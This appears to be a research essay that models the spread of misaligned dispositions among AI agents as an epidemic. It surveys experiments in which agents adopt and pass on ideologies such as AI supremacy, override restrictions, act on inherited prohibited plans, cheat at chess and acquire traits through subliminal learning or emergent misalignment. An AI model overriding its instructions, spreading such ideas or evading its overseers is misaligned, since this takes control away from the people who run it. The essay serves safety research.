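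Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behaviour on nine tests. One test measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, in each school or university subject. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly predicted that it would never do so in any subject. Across all nine tests, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was only 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but their answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour just as well, at 0.28. The models seem to have answered from a general idea of how AI assistants behave. This is a serious problem for tracking contagion with surveys, because an agent that answers this way might give the same answers before and after its own behaviour changes.

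The opposite error also occurs. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) prompted models to be agreeable. The models then described themselves as much more agreeable but gave in to users' opinions no more often than before. A survey would have counted them as converted, even though this behaviour had not changed. However, Han and colleagues chose their tests from links between personality and behaviour in humans, and a model could be agreeable in ways those tests don't measure.

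Prompts do change actions when the two are more directly connected. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) reports that agents using websites acted more in line with a value when it was in their prompt, and that agents with the same value behaved alike. Some agents only talked about their value, for example by invoking universalism, a concern for everyone's welfare, and then clicking on a discount.

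As evidence of an agent's values, its files fall between its answers and its actions. Papadopoulos and colleagues judge whether an idea has infected an agent mainly by its files. They also passed ideologies along chains of up to ten encounters and questioned the agents on the way. In some chains the infection rate did not fall, but the agents' answers showed less and less of the original ideology, so the idea that was spreading had changed. One message, for example, began as a call for AI rights and ended as a custom of treating the next agent as a real mind.

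Overriding should therefore be measured by how often an agent actually overrides in a fixed set of test situations. This takes a lot of resources, and an agent might behave differently if it recognised the test. But a recruitment rate estimated from questionnaires could instead measure how quickly agents learn to talk about overriding.

### The missing uncommitted class

Unlike the new voters in the two-ideology model, newly started AI agents already have trained dispositions. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 characters and recorded the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The characters' activations differed most along a direction running from figures such as ghosts and bards to consultants and reviewers. The models' default behaviour, from which a new agent starts, lay almost at the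 consultants' end.

Models that have not yet had this training are closer to uncommitted. Han and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions made their answers to personality questions about 40 percent less variable. But Lu and colleagues found the same main direction in versions without this training too, and working agents normally run on the trained versions. In *When Models Choose the Question* (2026), a study of philosophical discussions between models, one participant is a "blank slate" because its prompt assigns it no values, though its weights still reflect its training.

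An agent can still be uncommitted on a particular question. Few developers train a model for or against campaigning on behalf of whales, one of the causes that Papadopoulos and colleagues spread among agents. For a cause like this, the uncommitted share s could start close to 1. For deference, it is probably close to 0, because developers train their models to follow instructions. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found that agents with no task or identity were more susceptible, so a lack of other commitments seems to matter too.

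If s is zero, the equations change character. Recruitment from the uncommitted disappears, because there is nobody to recruit. Let A be the trained default, deference, and let B be overriding. An agent that stops overriding doesn't become neutral but returns to A. The share of overriding agents then follows

v′ = φ·v·(1 − v) − δ·v

This is the SIS model, with deferring agents as the susceptible group. Overriding has a reproduction number of φ/δ, so it dies out if φ is smaller than δ.

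In this version, deference can't die out as long as some overriding agents lapse, because each lapse returns an agent to deference even if no other agent is spreading it. The model now describes one disposition spreading against a default instead of two competing ideologies, and a developer needs only two rates, φ and δ, instead of four.

Two ideologies could still compete if different developers trained rival defaults into their models. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that this is rare for everyday values. Among the five American and five Chinese models tested, the correlations between models' choices were all between 0.99 and 1. But these figures compare average profiles over thousands of dilemmas, and averages can hide many differences in individual cases. The average human profile also had a correlation of 0.99 with the models' profile, even though individual people differed widely.

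Models seem to differ more when they work as agents. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour across situations was specific to that model. The figure was about 4 percent for which subjects are hard for a model, but up to about 97 percent in tests of whether agents keep to a company's policies. Because these figures depend on which models are compared, Blandfort and Pawar treat them as a ranking of the tests. The ranking still suggests looking for rival defaults in how agents handle rules, since deference and overriding would show there.

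### Holding both at once

If each set of weights counts as one member, deference and overriding aren't mutually exclusive, because the same model can defer in one session and override in another. Counting each session as a member removes most of this problem, but a model can also switch from one to the other partway through a session.

Lu and colleagues tracked how far models moved from their default persona toward other characters during conversations. Coding and practical questions kept the models near the default, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature drew them away. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Holding its activations within the normal range prevented this. Lu and colleagues conclude that training ties models only "loosely" to their default persona.

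The equations allow members to change compartments, so drift alone is not a problem for them. But a session's position between two characters is a matter of degree. A session halfway between them fits no compartment, and any cutoff would be partly arbitrary.

Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the gradations may matter less than they seem to, because models tend to settle into a few stable regions, each corresponding to a coherent persona. Besides the default assistant, they identify a malicious persona and one that claims to be conscious. Models trained on different kinds of harmful material, such as bad medical advice and advice on extreme sports, shifted in much the same direction, and a model that had turned malicious during a conversation was hard to change back. Beckmann and Butlin call this evidence partial, but if such regions exist, they are natural compartments for a contagion model.

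They also tested how a persona lasts through a session. They took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as conscious, left the text unchanged, and shifted the stored internal record of the model's own earlier replies towards the default by about 15 percent. Asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original record and a "language model" every time with the edited one. This preliminary result for one model suggests that a session carries its persona forward partly through the stored record of the model's past replies, which supports treating the session as something with a state of its own.

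Agents with lasting memory can also hold a mixture of values. The agents in Papadopoulos and colleagues' chains started with a default file with instructions to be helpful, and some added the new ideology to it without deleting anything. One campaign for AI supremacy produced an agent that described itself as resourceful and direct, and was waiting for humans to tell it what to do. This agent doesn't clearly count as either converted or unconverted.

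### The price of more compartments

The standard reply to these objections is to add compartments to the model, such as one for weak adherents, one for agents that hold both dispositions, and separate ones for each context. McCluskey and Santoprete's larger model of two ideologies already has five compartments.

The number of compartments grows quickly, though. Suppose an agent can defer, override or do neither on each of the three platforms in the opening example. It then has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible profiles, with 702 possible direct moves between them. Allowing an agent to change on only one platform at a time reduces this to 162 moves. Assuming that its behaviour on one platform doesn't affect how it changes on another leaves 18 distinct rates, compared with four in the one-population model. Each simplification is an assumption about agents that someone would have to check. Vitanov and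 colleagues acknowledge that their ideology model has many parameters. They also find that chaos becomes possible with more than two ideologies, so a larger model can also be harder to forecast with.

Whether the 27 profiles are necessary depends on how much an agent's dispositions on different platforms change together. If overriding is part of a persona, an agent that starts overriding on the forum will soon do so on the other platforms too, and a few compartments will be enough. If it is a habit tied to one platform, the profiles have to be kept separate. A developer could find out which is true by taking agents that have begun to override on the forum and testing them on the software service.

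Some extra compartments are worth adding. In the chains where the ideology faded, a model with only "infected" and "not infected" compartments would have matched the rate of spread but would not have shown that the ideology disappeared. Adding a compartment for agents that pass on a message without holding the view it originally expressed would capture both. Estimating the rates at which agents enter and leave that compartment would require measuring both what each agent passes on and what it does.

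## Spread by conversation and stored memory

Suppose an overriding agent posts a note on the forum about how to get round a restriction. The note spreads overriding only if another agent reads it into its context, starts to act on it, writes something into its files so that the idea outlasts the session, and passes the idea on in a later session.

Multiplying the numbers for these steps gives the reproduction number. Suppose an overriding agent reaches ten others before the operator resets it. If half of them act on the note, 40 percent of those record it, and half of those later pass it on, the agent produces 10 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1 new spreader, so overriding only just sustains itself. Models of human ideology have no separate number for the recording step, because people who change their minds normally still remember it the next day. Models of AI agents need one because an agent can change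 its behaviour completely and be back at its default an hour later.

### Six agents on a coding project

Papadopoulos and colleagues studied all four steps, starting with a team of six agents that worked through a queue of programming tasks. Each agent ran for 30 turns. Ordinary agents could edit shared files, message each other and keep a private memory file. The researchers gave one agent messaging as its only tool and a system prompt containing an ideology and a drive to spread it. They had used a language model to rewrite these prompts over several generations, keeping the versions that spread best. Two of the ideologies were benign (concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems) and two were harmful (the dominance of one country and the dominance of AI over humans).

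At the end of a run, a message told each ordinary agent that its context was about to be wiped and gave it one last turn to save what was important to it. A language model then scored the memory files from 0 to 3. An agent counted as infected only if its file scored 3, meaning that the file clearly argued for the ideology.

The benign ideas spread on nearly every model. AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The researchers also tried to evolve harmful ideologies specifically for Haiku, and failed every time. Even on Gemini 3 Flash, seriously harmful actions were rare. Agents often wrote manifestos and scripts to preserve the ideology, but they tried to contact the system hosting their workspace in only one of 20 trials.

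Some converts also turned against the agents that resisted. In a run promoting Chinese hegemony, one agent described the network as "83% pure" (five of six agents) and called for the sixth to be cut off. The two-ideology equations have no term for expulsion. If converts expel their opponents, their share of the population rises without their persuading anyone, and anyone who measured only shares would overestimate the conversion rate.

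In these runs, the first agent could message all five others, so the ideology could reach the whole team without any convert recruiting anyone. The first agent also had the ideology in its system prompt, which makes it more like a committed agent in Xie and colleagues' model than an ordinary adherent. The researchers therefore also tested a setup where the first agent could message only one teammate, who could message the rest. Adoption was then low, because the ideology usually failed to spread from that teammate to the others. This result is more informative, because a reproduction number measures how many others each convert recruits. But the researchers had selected prompts that worked well when one agent could message everyone, and prompts selected for the longer route might have done better.

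### A chain of brief encounters

Papadopoulos and colleagues selected for that in their second experiment, the chain of encounters between agents that lose their context after each one. The two agents in an encounter take ten turns each. Each has a memory file and an identity file, whose text becomes part of its system prompt whenever it starts up. If a language model later finds the idea in the files of the agent that was new to it, that agent goes on to meet another that has never encountered the idea. The researchers ran a fixed number of encounters at each hop because the number needed to follow every convert would have grown exponentially.

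Besides ideologies, they tested four ideas that told an agent to do something, ranging from saving an advertisement for a cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files. For these four, they recorded why encounters failed:

| Agent carrying the idea | Infected the newcomer | Failed because of the carrier | Failed because of the newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Convert with the idea in its identity file | 55% | 23% | 22% |
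| Convert with the idea only in other files | 17% | 68% | 14% |

The idea spread poorly from other files mainly because the carrier often failed to bring it up. Excluding encounters that failed because of the carrier, converts with the idea in their identity file succeeded about 71 percent of the time and the others about 55 percent. That gap is much smaller than the gap across all encounters, where the rates were 55 and 17 percent. Where an agent stores an idea therefore has a large effect on how often it spreads the idea, even among equally persuaded agents.

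An idea spreads exponentially if each convert meets more than 1/p new agents, where p is the chance that a meeting converts the new agent. Eighty-eight percent of converts had the idea in their identity file, so the average p was about 50 percent and the threshold was about two new agents. If every convert had stored the idea elsewhere, the threshold would have been about six.

This is the most direct measurement of any rate in the two-ideology model, but it covers only part of that rate. For a cause such as whale welfare, on which new agents have no position, p is the persuasion part of the recruitment rate β. For an idea that conflicts with an agent's training, p is part of the conversion rate φ instead. Both rates also depend on how often agents meet, which the researchers set themselves. The chain reveals little about the exit rate δ, because each convert met its newcomers in its next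 session. The 50 percent figure applies to unusually contagious ideas, since the researchers kept the versions that spread best. The idea that agents should leak secrets never spread on Haiku, despite several attempts to evolve it.

The rate also varied greatly between models. Agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 were immune. Even the first agent rejected the instructions in its own identity file and warned the newcomer about them. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, but less so when its identity file was empty. GPT-5.4, which had been immune to AI supremacy in the coding team, was about as susceptible as Haiku to the four action ideas. So a model that is immune to one idea can be susceptible to another, and a more capable model isn't always more resistant.

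Giving agents programming tasks reduced the spread, mostly because agents that had already adopted the idea were distracted by their project files when they started up and didn't mention it. A drop in infections after agents are given more work therefore would not by itself show that they had become harder to persuade.

Some ideologies faded along the chain because agents paraphrased the message and mixed it with the helpful character described in their default identity file. The versions that kept their meaning were mostly those agents copied word for word.

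### Immunity by warning

The most effective defence was a short paragraph in the identity file. It told the agent that some agents had caught self-spreading patterns of thought, that a request to do something and pass it on was a sign of one, and that it should refuse such requests. With this warning, infections by the four action ideas fell to almost nothing. Papadopoulos and colleagues then evolved new versions of the ideas over 15 generations against warned agents running on Haiku. None of the more than 150 versions they tested spread beyond the first hop.

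In epidemic terms, the warning is a vaccine, and not every agent needs it. Suppose each convert meets four new agents and infects half of them, so the reproduction number (R0) is 2. If half of all agents have the warning and agents mix evenly, a convert infects only one other on average, and the idea stops growing. In general, the share of agents that needs the warning is 1 − 1/R0.

Besides resisting the idea, warned agents often persuaded the infected agent to remove it from its identity file, and one cured agent added a note telling itself to be more sceptical in future. In the two-ideology model, this is conversion in the opposite direction, with scepticism as the rival ideology. But only infected agents continued to the next hop in the chain, so the experiment doesn't show whether cured agents go on to cure others.

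The warning works by describing a feature these ideas share, an explicit request to pass them on. According to the researchers, every successful version needed such a request. The note in the forum example has none. It describes a way around a restriction, and other agents may repeat it because the method works. A warning about self-spreading ideas might not stop that, and the experiment did not test whether it would.

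### Attempts on a real network

Outside the laboratory, the researchers looked for self-spreading ideas on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They started with 1.4 million posts written up to March 2026 and removed a large spam campaign. They then used keywords and a language model to find about 2,000 posts that tried to start a self-spreading idea. Those posts came from only about 400 accounts.

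The largest attempt was a request that agents post in a particular forum and repeat the request in all their future posts. Seven accounts, posting at the same regular intervals, produced most of the activity. Some other agents complied, but they all stopped when the seven accounts did. This is the expected pattern when the reproduction number is below 1 and somebody keeps introducing new cases, since activity declines quickly once the source stops. The only partial exception was a mock religion called Crustafarianism, whose activity briefly outlasted its main promoter's. It was also popular among people, so human users may have helped spread it.

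The researchers' own attempts to spread the idea on a local copy of Moltbook also failed. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the idea. The 50 percent figure measured in private encounters is therefore a poor guide to how ideas spread on a public forum like the one in the opening example.

### Adopting and keeping another agent's plan

To study adoption, Wu and colleagues compared how often agents took prohibited actions during normal tasks, after inheriting unsafe work, and when asked directly. Agents did so in 0 to 5 percent of runs on normal tasks and 40 to 95 percent of runs with inherited unsafe work. DeepSeek V4 Flash took the prohibited action in 40 percent of runs when asked directly and 85 percent when it inherited the work. GLM-5.3 did so in 20 and 55 percent of runs, respectively. Qwen 3.8 27B did so in 90 and 95 percent, so inheriting the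 work made little difference to a model that usually complied when asked directly.

The comparison suggests that an agent's refusals are a poor measure of how easily it picks up a disposition from another agent. In a contagion model, the 40 to 95 percent rate would be the chance of conversion per exposure, for one very strong kind of exposure. When the researchers cut the inherited record short in tests of two AI models, the rate fell to between 0 and 20 percent. They did not measure how often agents encounter such material or whether they pass it on. They also did not measure recovery, because in some of the runs without a prohibited action the agent ran out of time or did nothing useful.

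The figure for normal tasks corresponds to how often a disposition appears without any contact, which the two-ideology equations leave out. Wu and colleagues call this accidental mutation. They ran each of the 20 scenarios once per condition, and they calculate that a result of 0 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 percent. Far lower rates would still matter in a large population. If one session in 10,000 began to override without contact, a million sessions would contain about 100 independent first cases.

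The best evidence on the exit rate comes from Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*. They had agents with a misaligned goal leave notes in a memory that later agents read. These later agents did not have the goal themselves but often acted on the notes. To see how long the effect lasted, the researchers inserted up to 100 sessions of unrelated work and tested for it after every ten.

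In eight of the cases, the unrelated work added many notes to the memory. In five of these, the inherited goal remained almost as effective after 100 sessions as at the start, which implies an exit rate close to zero. In the other three, which involved the most harmful goals, it faded. One of these goals ended when a later session classified it as malicious and added a warning to the memory.

A single exit rate δ would describe these cases badly, because some goals hardly faded while another ended abruptly. The experiment probably also overstates how long goals would last in practice, because agents in the sessions in between could add notes but not delete any.

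### Contagion or a response to competition

Agents can also influence each other without any message asking them to change. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had language models play more than 3,500 three-player games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which a player can gain by betraying a partner who cooperates. Each game had five rounds, and in each round the players chatted briefly before choosing their moves. Before and after each game, the researchers measured 12 traits with yes-or-no questions, scoring each trait by the share of answers that fit it.

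In some games, all three players had a default prompt that called them competitive game players. In others, one player had this prompt, one had a prompt that also valued cooperation, and one had a prompt to win by any means, including deception. The researchers reported changes only for a default player. Averaging their results for the four antisocial traits, which include Machiavellianism and the belief that the ends justify the means, gives these changes in percentage points:

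| Model | All players default | Mixed group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +10.5 | +35.0 | +24.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +13.5 | +22.8 | +9.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +0.3 | +1.8 | +1.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | −7.8 | −6.5 | +1.3 |

Chang and colleagues call the effect "misalignment contagion", but the first column shows that about three fifths of DeepSeek's increase and three tenths of Llama's also occurred without a malicious player, when all the players began with the same default prompt. That prompt told them to compete, and the games rewarded betrayal. Under the rules of one version, the player with the lowest score would be shut down. These conditions might make a group of agents more ruthless even if no agent influenced another.

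Two of the models do not fit a general account of contagion. Qwen became less antisocial in both kinds of group. Antisocial traits in gpt-oss hardly changed on average, while four of the six prosocial traits, such as the desire to cooperate with copies of itself, increased.

The last column is better evidence of influence between agents, and the effect there is large for Llama. But it could reflect retaliation, since a player that has just lost points to a liar may agree more readily that the ends justify the means without having taken on the liar's disposition. Testing an opponent that made the same moves but never chatted would help separate the effect of the malicious player's moves from the effect of its messages.

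Another result suggests that the prompt matters. When the researchers repeated the default prompt at every turn in mixed groups, the antisocial traits increased further, and Qwen's average change went from −6.5 to +8.5 points. They explain that the prompt does not describe a model's cooperative tendencies, so repeating it does not reinforce them. Repeatedly reading that it is a competitive player may also make a model more competitive.

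For Llama and DeepSeek, the last column only roughly indicates the conversion rate φ. A 25-point rise in a questionnaire score doesn't show how many agents changed sides, and questionnaire answers are weak evidence of behaviour. The experiment also stopped after one game, so it didn't test how long the change lasts or whether a changed player would change others.

### Influence that fades with distance

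In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) studied a kind of influence that weakened as it passed from agent to agent, which clearly violates a compartment model's assumption that all converts are alike. They instructed the first of six agents in a chain to love a number that the underlying model associated with an animal. The agents then talked about the number without mentioning the animal. The first agent went on to name lions as its favourite animal hundreds of times more often than usual. By the sixth agent, the increase was about threefold on average. Compared with conversations about random numbers, the effect was still statistically detectable in the sixth agent for only three of the ten animals tested.

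The researchers also looked for numbers that made a model more or less truthful. In a chain of three agents, the last agent's accuracy on a test of common misconceptions differed by 1.3 percentage points between the best and worst numbers. This difference is too small to count any agent as converted. The experiment measures how much of a bias survives each step, and the two-ideology model has no parameter for that.

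More ordinary influence can also fade. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) describes chains in which some agents saw a coordinated set of social media comments before passing on their judgement. When later agents could not see the comments, the shift in judgement shrank by 54 percent over two handoffs. The shift lasted better when every agent could see the comments. On a forum where old posts stay visible, repeated exposure to the original post may therefore matter more than transmission between agents.

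### Two rivals in one population

All of these experiments introduce one idea to a population that starts in its default state. A search found no experiment in which two rival ideas were each spread by the AI agents that had adopted them.

In the closest study, *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, Nasim and Fay (2026) ran two opposing campaigns among 30 agents. Every round, each agent read the opinions of about four others and rewrote its own. One campaigner argued for a claim and the other against it, with equal budgets, for 25 rounds, followed by eight rounds without campaigning. Nasim and Fay also paired each run with a matching run without any campaign, to see what would have happened anyway.

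Without a campaign, the average opinion drifted by up to 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1, towards rejecting false claims and accepting well-supported ones. On three contested claims, such as that remote work lowers productivity, the two campaigners moved opinion in opposite directions when each worked alone. When both campaigned, the result was between their separate effects or close to zero. None of the effects faded during the quiet rounds, so the exit rate appears to be low, at least over eight rounds.

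On claims with a clear answer, agents often failed to argue for their assigned side. The agent assigned to argue that a childhood vaccine causes autism argued the opposite in 97 percent of its messages. The agent assigned to deny that vaccination has reduced child mortality increased belief that it has, partly because more than half of its messages supported the claim. The two-ideology model assumes that adherents promote their own side, so researchers who apply it to language models have to check whether they do.

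Agents in this experiment influenced each other through the opinions they posted, but the campaigners were outside the population and their converts did not become campaigners. Their campaigning was closer to the mass communication in Vitanov and colleagues' model than to recruitment by adherents. The equations also have no term for the drift.

In experiments on conventions, two options compete within one population. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) summarises a study by Flint and colleagues in which agents had to agree on one of two words. Talking to each other could strengthen or reverse the agents' initial preference, or create one where they had none. Above a certain population size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that when different models share a population, the stronger model's choice wins. Values could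 behave differently, since giving up a value is harder for an agent than changing a word. But the second result suggests that φ would depend on which models held each ideology, as well as on the ideologies themselves.

A small change to the chain of encounters could supply the missing measurement. Researchers could infect some agents with one idea and others with its rival, then have the two groups meet. The share of encounters in which each side converted the other would give the conversion half of the model, which nobody appears to have measured for two spreading ideologies. Papadopoulos and colleagues' cured agents suggest that conversion can go both ways, but only one side in those encounters was trying to spread its idea.

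## Spread through training data and copied weights

None of the experiments on conversation and memory files changed a model's weights. But an overriding agent could also affect a model that never reads the forum, if a developer trains that model on text the agent wrote. Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, where AI systems now write some of the pages. They then fine-tune the model, adjusting its weights further on a much smaller set of examples, which another model often writes. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. A developer can also copy another model's weights or merge the weights of several models into one, neither of which requires text.

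A disposition that arrives by any of these routes is in the weights, so every session of the new model starts with it.

### Subliminal learning

Deleting every training example that mentions overriding might not stop it from spreading this way. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model trained on another model's output can acquire that model's trait even when the data has no apparent connection to the trait. They named the effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers give one copy of a language model, the teacher, a system prompt that says it loves cats. They ask it to continue lists of random numbers and keep only the replies that contain nothing but numbers. Then they fine-tune a second copy, the student, on those replies, without the cat prompt. The student often names the cat when asked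 for its favourite animal.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* that the filter in Cloud and colleagues' experiments removed 23 to 38 percent of the number data, and that each student trained on 10,000 examples. The effect's strength depends heavily on how the student trains. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. A student named the cat 3 percent of the time when training could change all its weights, and 87 percent of the time when training could change only a low-rank adapter, a very small add-on to the weights.

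When Feng and colleagues increased the data to 500,000 sequences, the student without an adapter also acquired a strong preference for cats. This counts against the view of Nief and colleagues, who had concluded from similar differences that subliminal learning is an artifact of such adapters. Feng and colleagues suggest that a preference for cats is a simple change that explains the whole pattern in the numbers, and that both adapters and larger datasets favour simple changes over memorising individual examples.

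*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how numbers can carry a preference. The cat prompt shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it generates. Training the student to reproduce those numbers shifts its own activations in much the same direction, which also changes what it says about animals. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher's activations while it generated numbers, the students acquired almost none of the preference. Different models represent the same concept by different directions, so one model's numbers should have little effect on a different model.

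That fits the original finding. Cloud and colleagues saw no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, according to Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, measured how much kinship matters, using small models that differ in known ways. They counted the students whose preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student, where the controls had trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference:

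| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

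The effect can therefore occur without a shared base model, but it is then usually small. Many of the strongest transfers between different models came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

Sharing a base model matters less when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of only the words the teacher chose. With this method, Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and teachers with the same base model as the student had no consistent advantage. However, the signal is less hidden with this method because the probabilities include those of animal names, and excluding the names greatly reduced the transfer. The method also requires the teacher's probabilities, which a rival developer may not have.

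Most of this research concerns favourite animals, which have little in common with overriding. Dubiński and colleagues studied a closer case, a teacher model that cheated at chess, for example by rewriting the position on the board. Students built from the same model were trained on numbers the teacher generated, using its probabilities. They then tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model, without this training, and at most 7.3 percent for students of non-cheating teachers. Like overriding, this kind of cheating puts finishing the task above the rules, and it spread through data that no reader would recognise as being about chess.

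Ordinary distillation can also pass on dispositions. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that all three students shifted towards their teachers' altered values, even though they trained only on tasks such as multiple-choice knowledge questions. *Imprinting* (2026) reports similar shifts in how readily students accept harm for the sake of a task. Qwen teachers produced consistent shifts, while Mistral teachers produced weaker and less regular ones.

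### When a narrow lesson changes the whole persona

Training can also produce a disposition that the teacher never had. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists many later cases of this "emergent misalignment", including some that followed training on harmless-looking facts.

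The effect seems to use a persona that the model already has. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the misalignment largely disappeared when the same insecure code was labelled as material for a security course. The paper also identifies a small set of directions in the model's activations that exist before any fine-tuning. Blocking them during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding them to a model without this fine-tuning produced it.

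In a contagion model, a mutation can therefore be large. A developer who fine-tunes a deferring model on a narrow task might get a model that overrides instructions everywhere, even though none of its ancestors or teachers was an overriding model.

The new persona can vary, though. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and found that models with similar rates of misalignment could differ greatly in what they did wrong. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that some models gave harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned.

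### Family trees

Developers often start from someone else's weights instead of training a model from scratch. This produces families of models, many of which are recorded on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86 million models there and found that models in the same family resemble each other more than unrelated models do. They also found that traits drift in consistent directions as developers modify each other's models. For example, licences become more permissive, and models that handle several languages are followed by versions that handle only English.

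These traits come from the models' descriptions and metadata, so they reflect developers' choices at least as much as inheritance through weights. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) provides more direct evidence of inheritance. It scores models' internal components by how much they help a model stay truthful, and finds that the pattern of scores survives fine-tuning within a family but has almost no correlation between unrelated families. However, these scores describe individual components rather than a model's dispositions.

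### A model of inheritance

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines a model tree in which the root is a pretrained model and every other model has exactly one parent, from which a developer fine-tuned it. To follow a disposition down such a tree, we need only two more numbers. If the parent overrides instructions, the child does too with probability h, the inheritance probability. If the parent defers, the child overrides with probability m, the mutation probability. The expected share of overriding models, p, then changes from one generation to the next as follows:

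p (next generation) = h·p + m·(1 − p)

Suppose that h is 0.8, m is 0.02, and developers derive three new models from each existing one. The table gives the expected number of overriding models in a family whose root overrides and in one whose root defers:

| Generation | Models | Overriding, if the root overrides | Overriding, if the root defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.4 (80%) | 0.06 (2%) |
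| 2 | 9 | 5.8 (64%) | 0.3 (4%) |
| 3 | 27 | 14.1 (52%) | 1.3 (5%) |

After three generations, overriding is about eleven times as common in one family as in the other, although both have the same h and m. The difference comes entirely from the two roots, and it would disappear over many generations as both families approached 9 percent, which is m/(1 − h + m). Someone who fitted the ideology model to these families would probably infer, mistakenly, that overriding recruits better in the family where it is more common.

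The reproduction number also means something different here. Each overriding model has 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 overriding children on average, well above 1, yet the overriding share in the first family falls from 100 to 52 percent. In the ideology model, every recruit comes from another compartment, so an ideology that recruits fast enough increases its share. Deferring models in a family tree also have children, so the overriding share rises only through mutation or if overriding models have more descendants than deferring ones.

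Overriding models could have more descendants if developers preferred to build on models that finish more tasks. Suppose each overriding model has four children and each deferring model has two, with h still 0.8 and no mutation. From any starting share above zero, overriding then moves towards 60 percent of each new generation. It can therefore displace a deferring majority even though models influence only their own offspring. The deciding rate is how often developers choose each kind of model as a parent.

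Influence in the tree runs only from parent to child, while in the ideology model either side can convert the other whenever they meet. Training runs may also be months apart, but when a developer replaces a deployed model with a newly trained one, all its sessions change at once. Because related models share ancestors, they tend to have the same disposition. In the example, a first-generation model that overrides has on average 5.8 overriding models among its nine grandchildren, while one that defers has 0.3. Testing 20 close relatives therefore reveals much less about the whole population than testing 20 unrelated models.

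### Measuring inheritance

The inheritance probability h depends on the route. An exact copy of the weights has every disposition of the original, so h is 1. For training on filtered outputs, the best evidence comes from Vo and colleagues, who passed a preference for owls down chains of ten generations. Each generation was a fresh copy of the same base model, fine-tuned only on numbers from the previous one. When asked questions about choosing an animal, the original teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first students in 55.6 percent of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1 percent.

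After the first step, each generation kept about 90 percent of the previous one's rate. If every step had lost as much as the first, only about 0.3 percent would have remained at the end. A single value of h therefore fits these figures badly. They also measure a different quantity, how often a model expresses a preference rather than how many models have it. They may be too high for a typical chain, too. The researchers tested three chains and chose two of the original teachers because most of their output survived the filter.

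A descendant can also inherit a disposition without showing it in its behaviour. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its activations remained shifted towards the original teachers' on every question. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a similar result in models with emergent misalignment. Further training on harmless examples reduced bad behaviour in standard tests, but it persisted under a system prompt about coding, which resembled the original training. A developer who tested only the standard context would count such a disposition as lost and underestimate h.

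Merging complicates the tree because it gives a model several parents. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses Hugging Face records with about 1.86 million models and 3.02 million links from parent to child. A tree has fewer links than models, so either many models have several parents or the records count some relationships more than once. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a merged model may inherit or amplify its parents' security weaknesses. If one parent overrides and the other defers, the contagion model needs a separate inheritance probability for that combination, which these sources do not provide.

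### Feedback through published text

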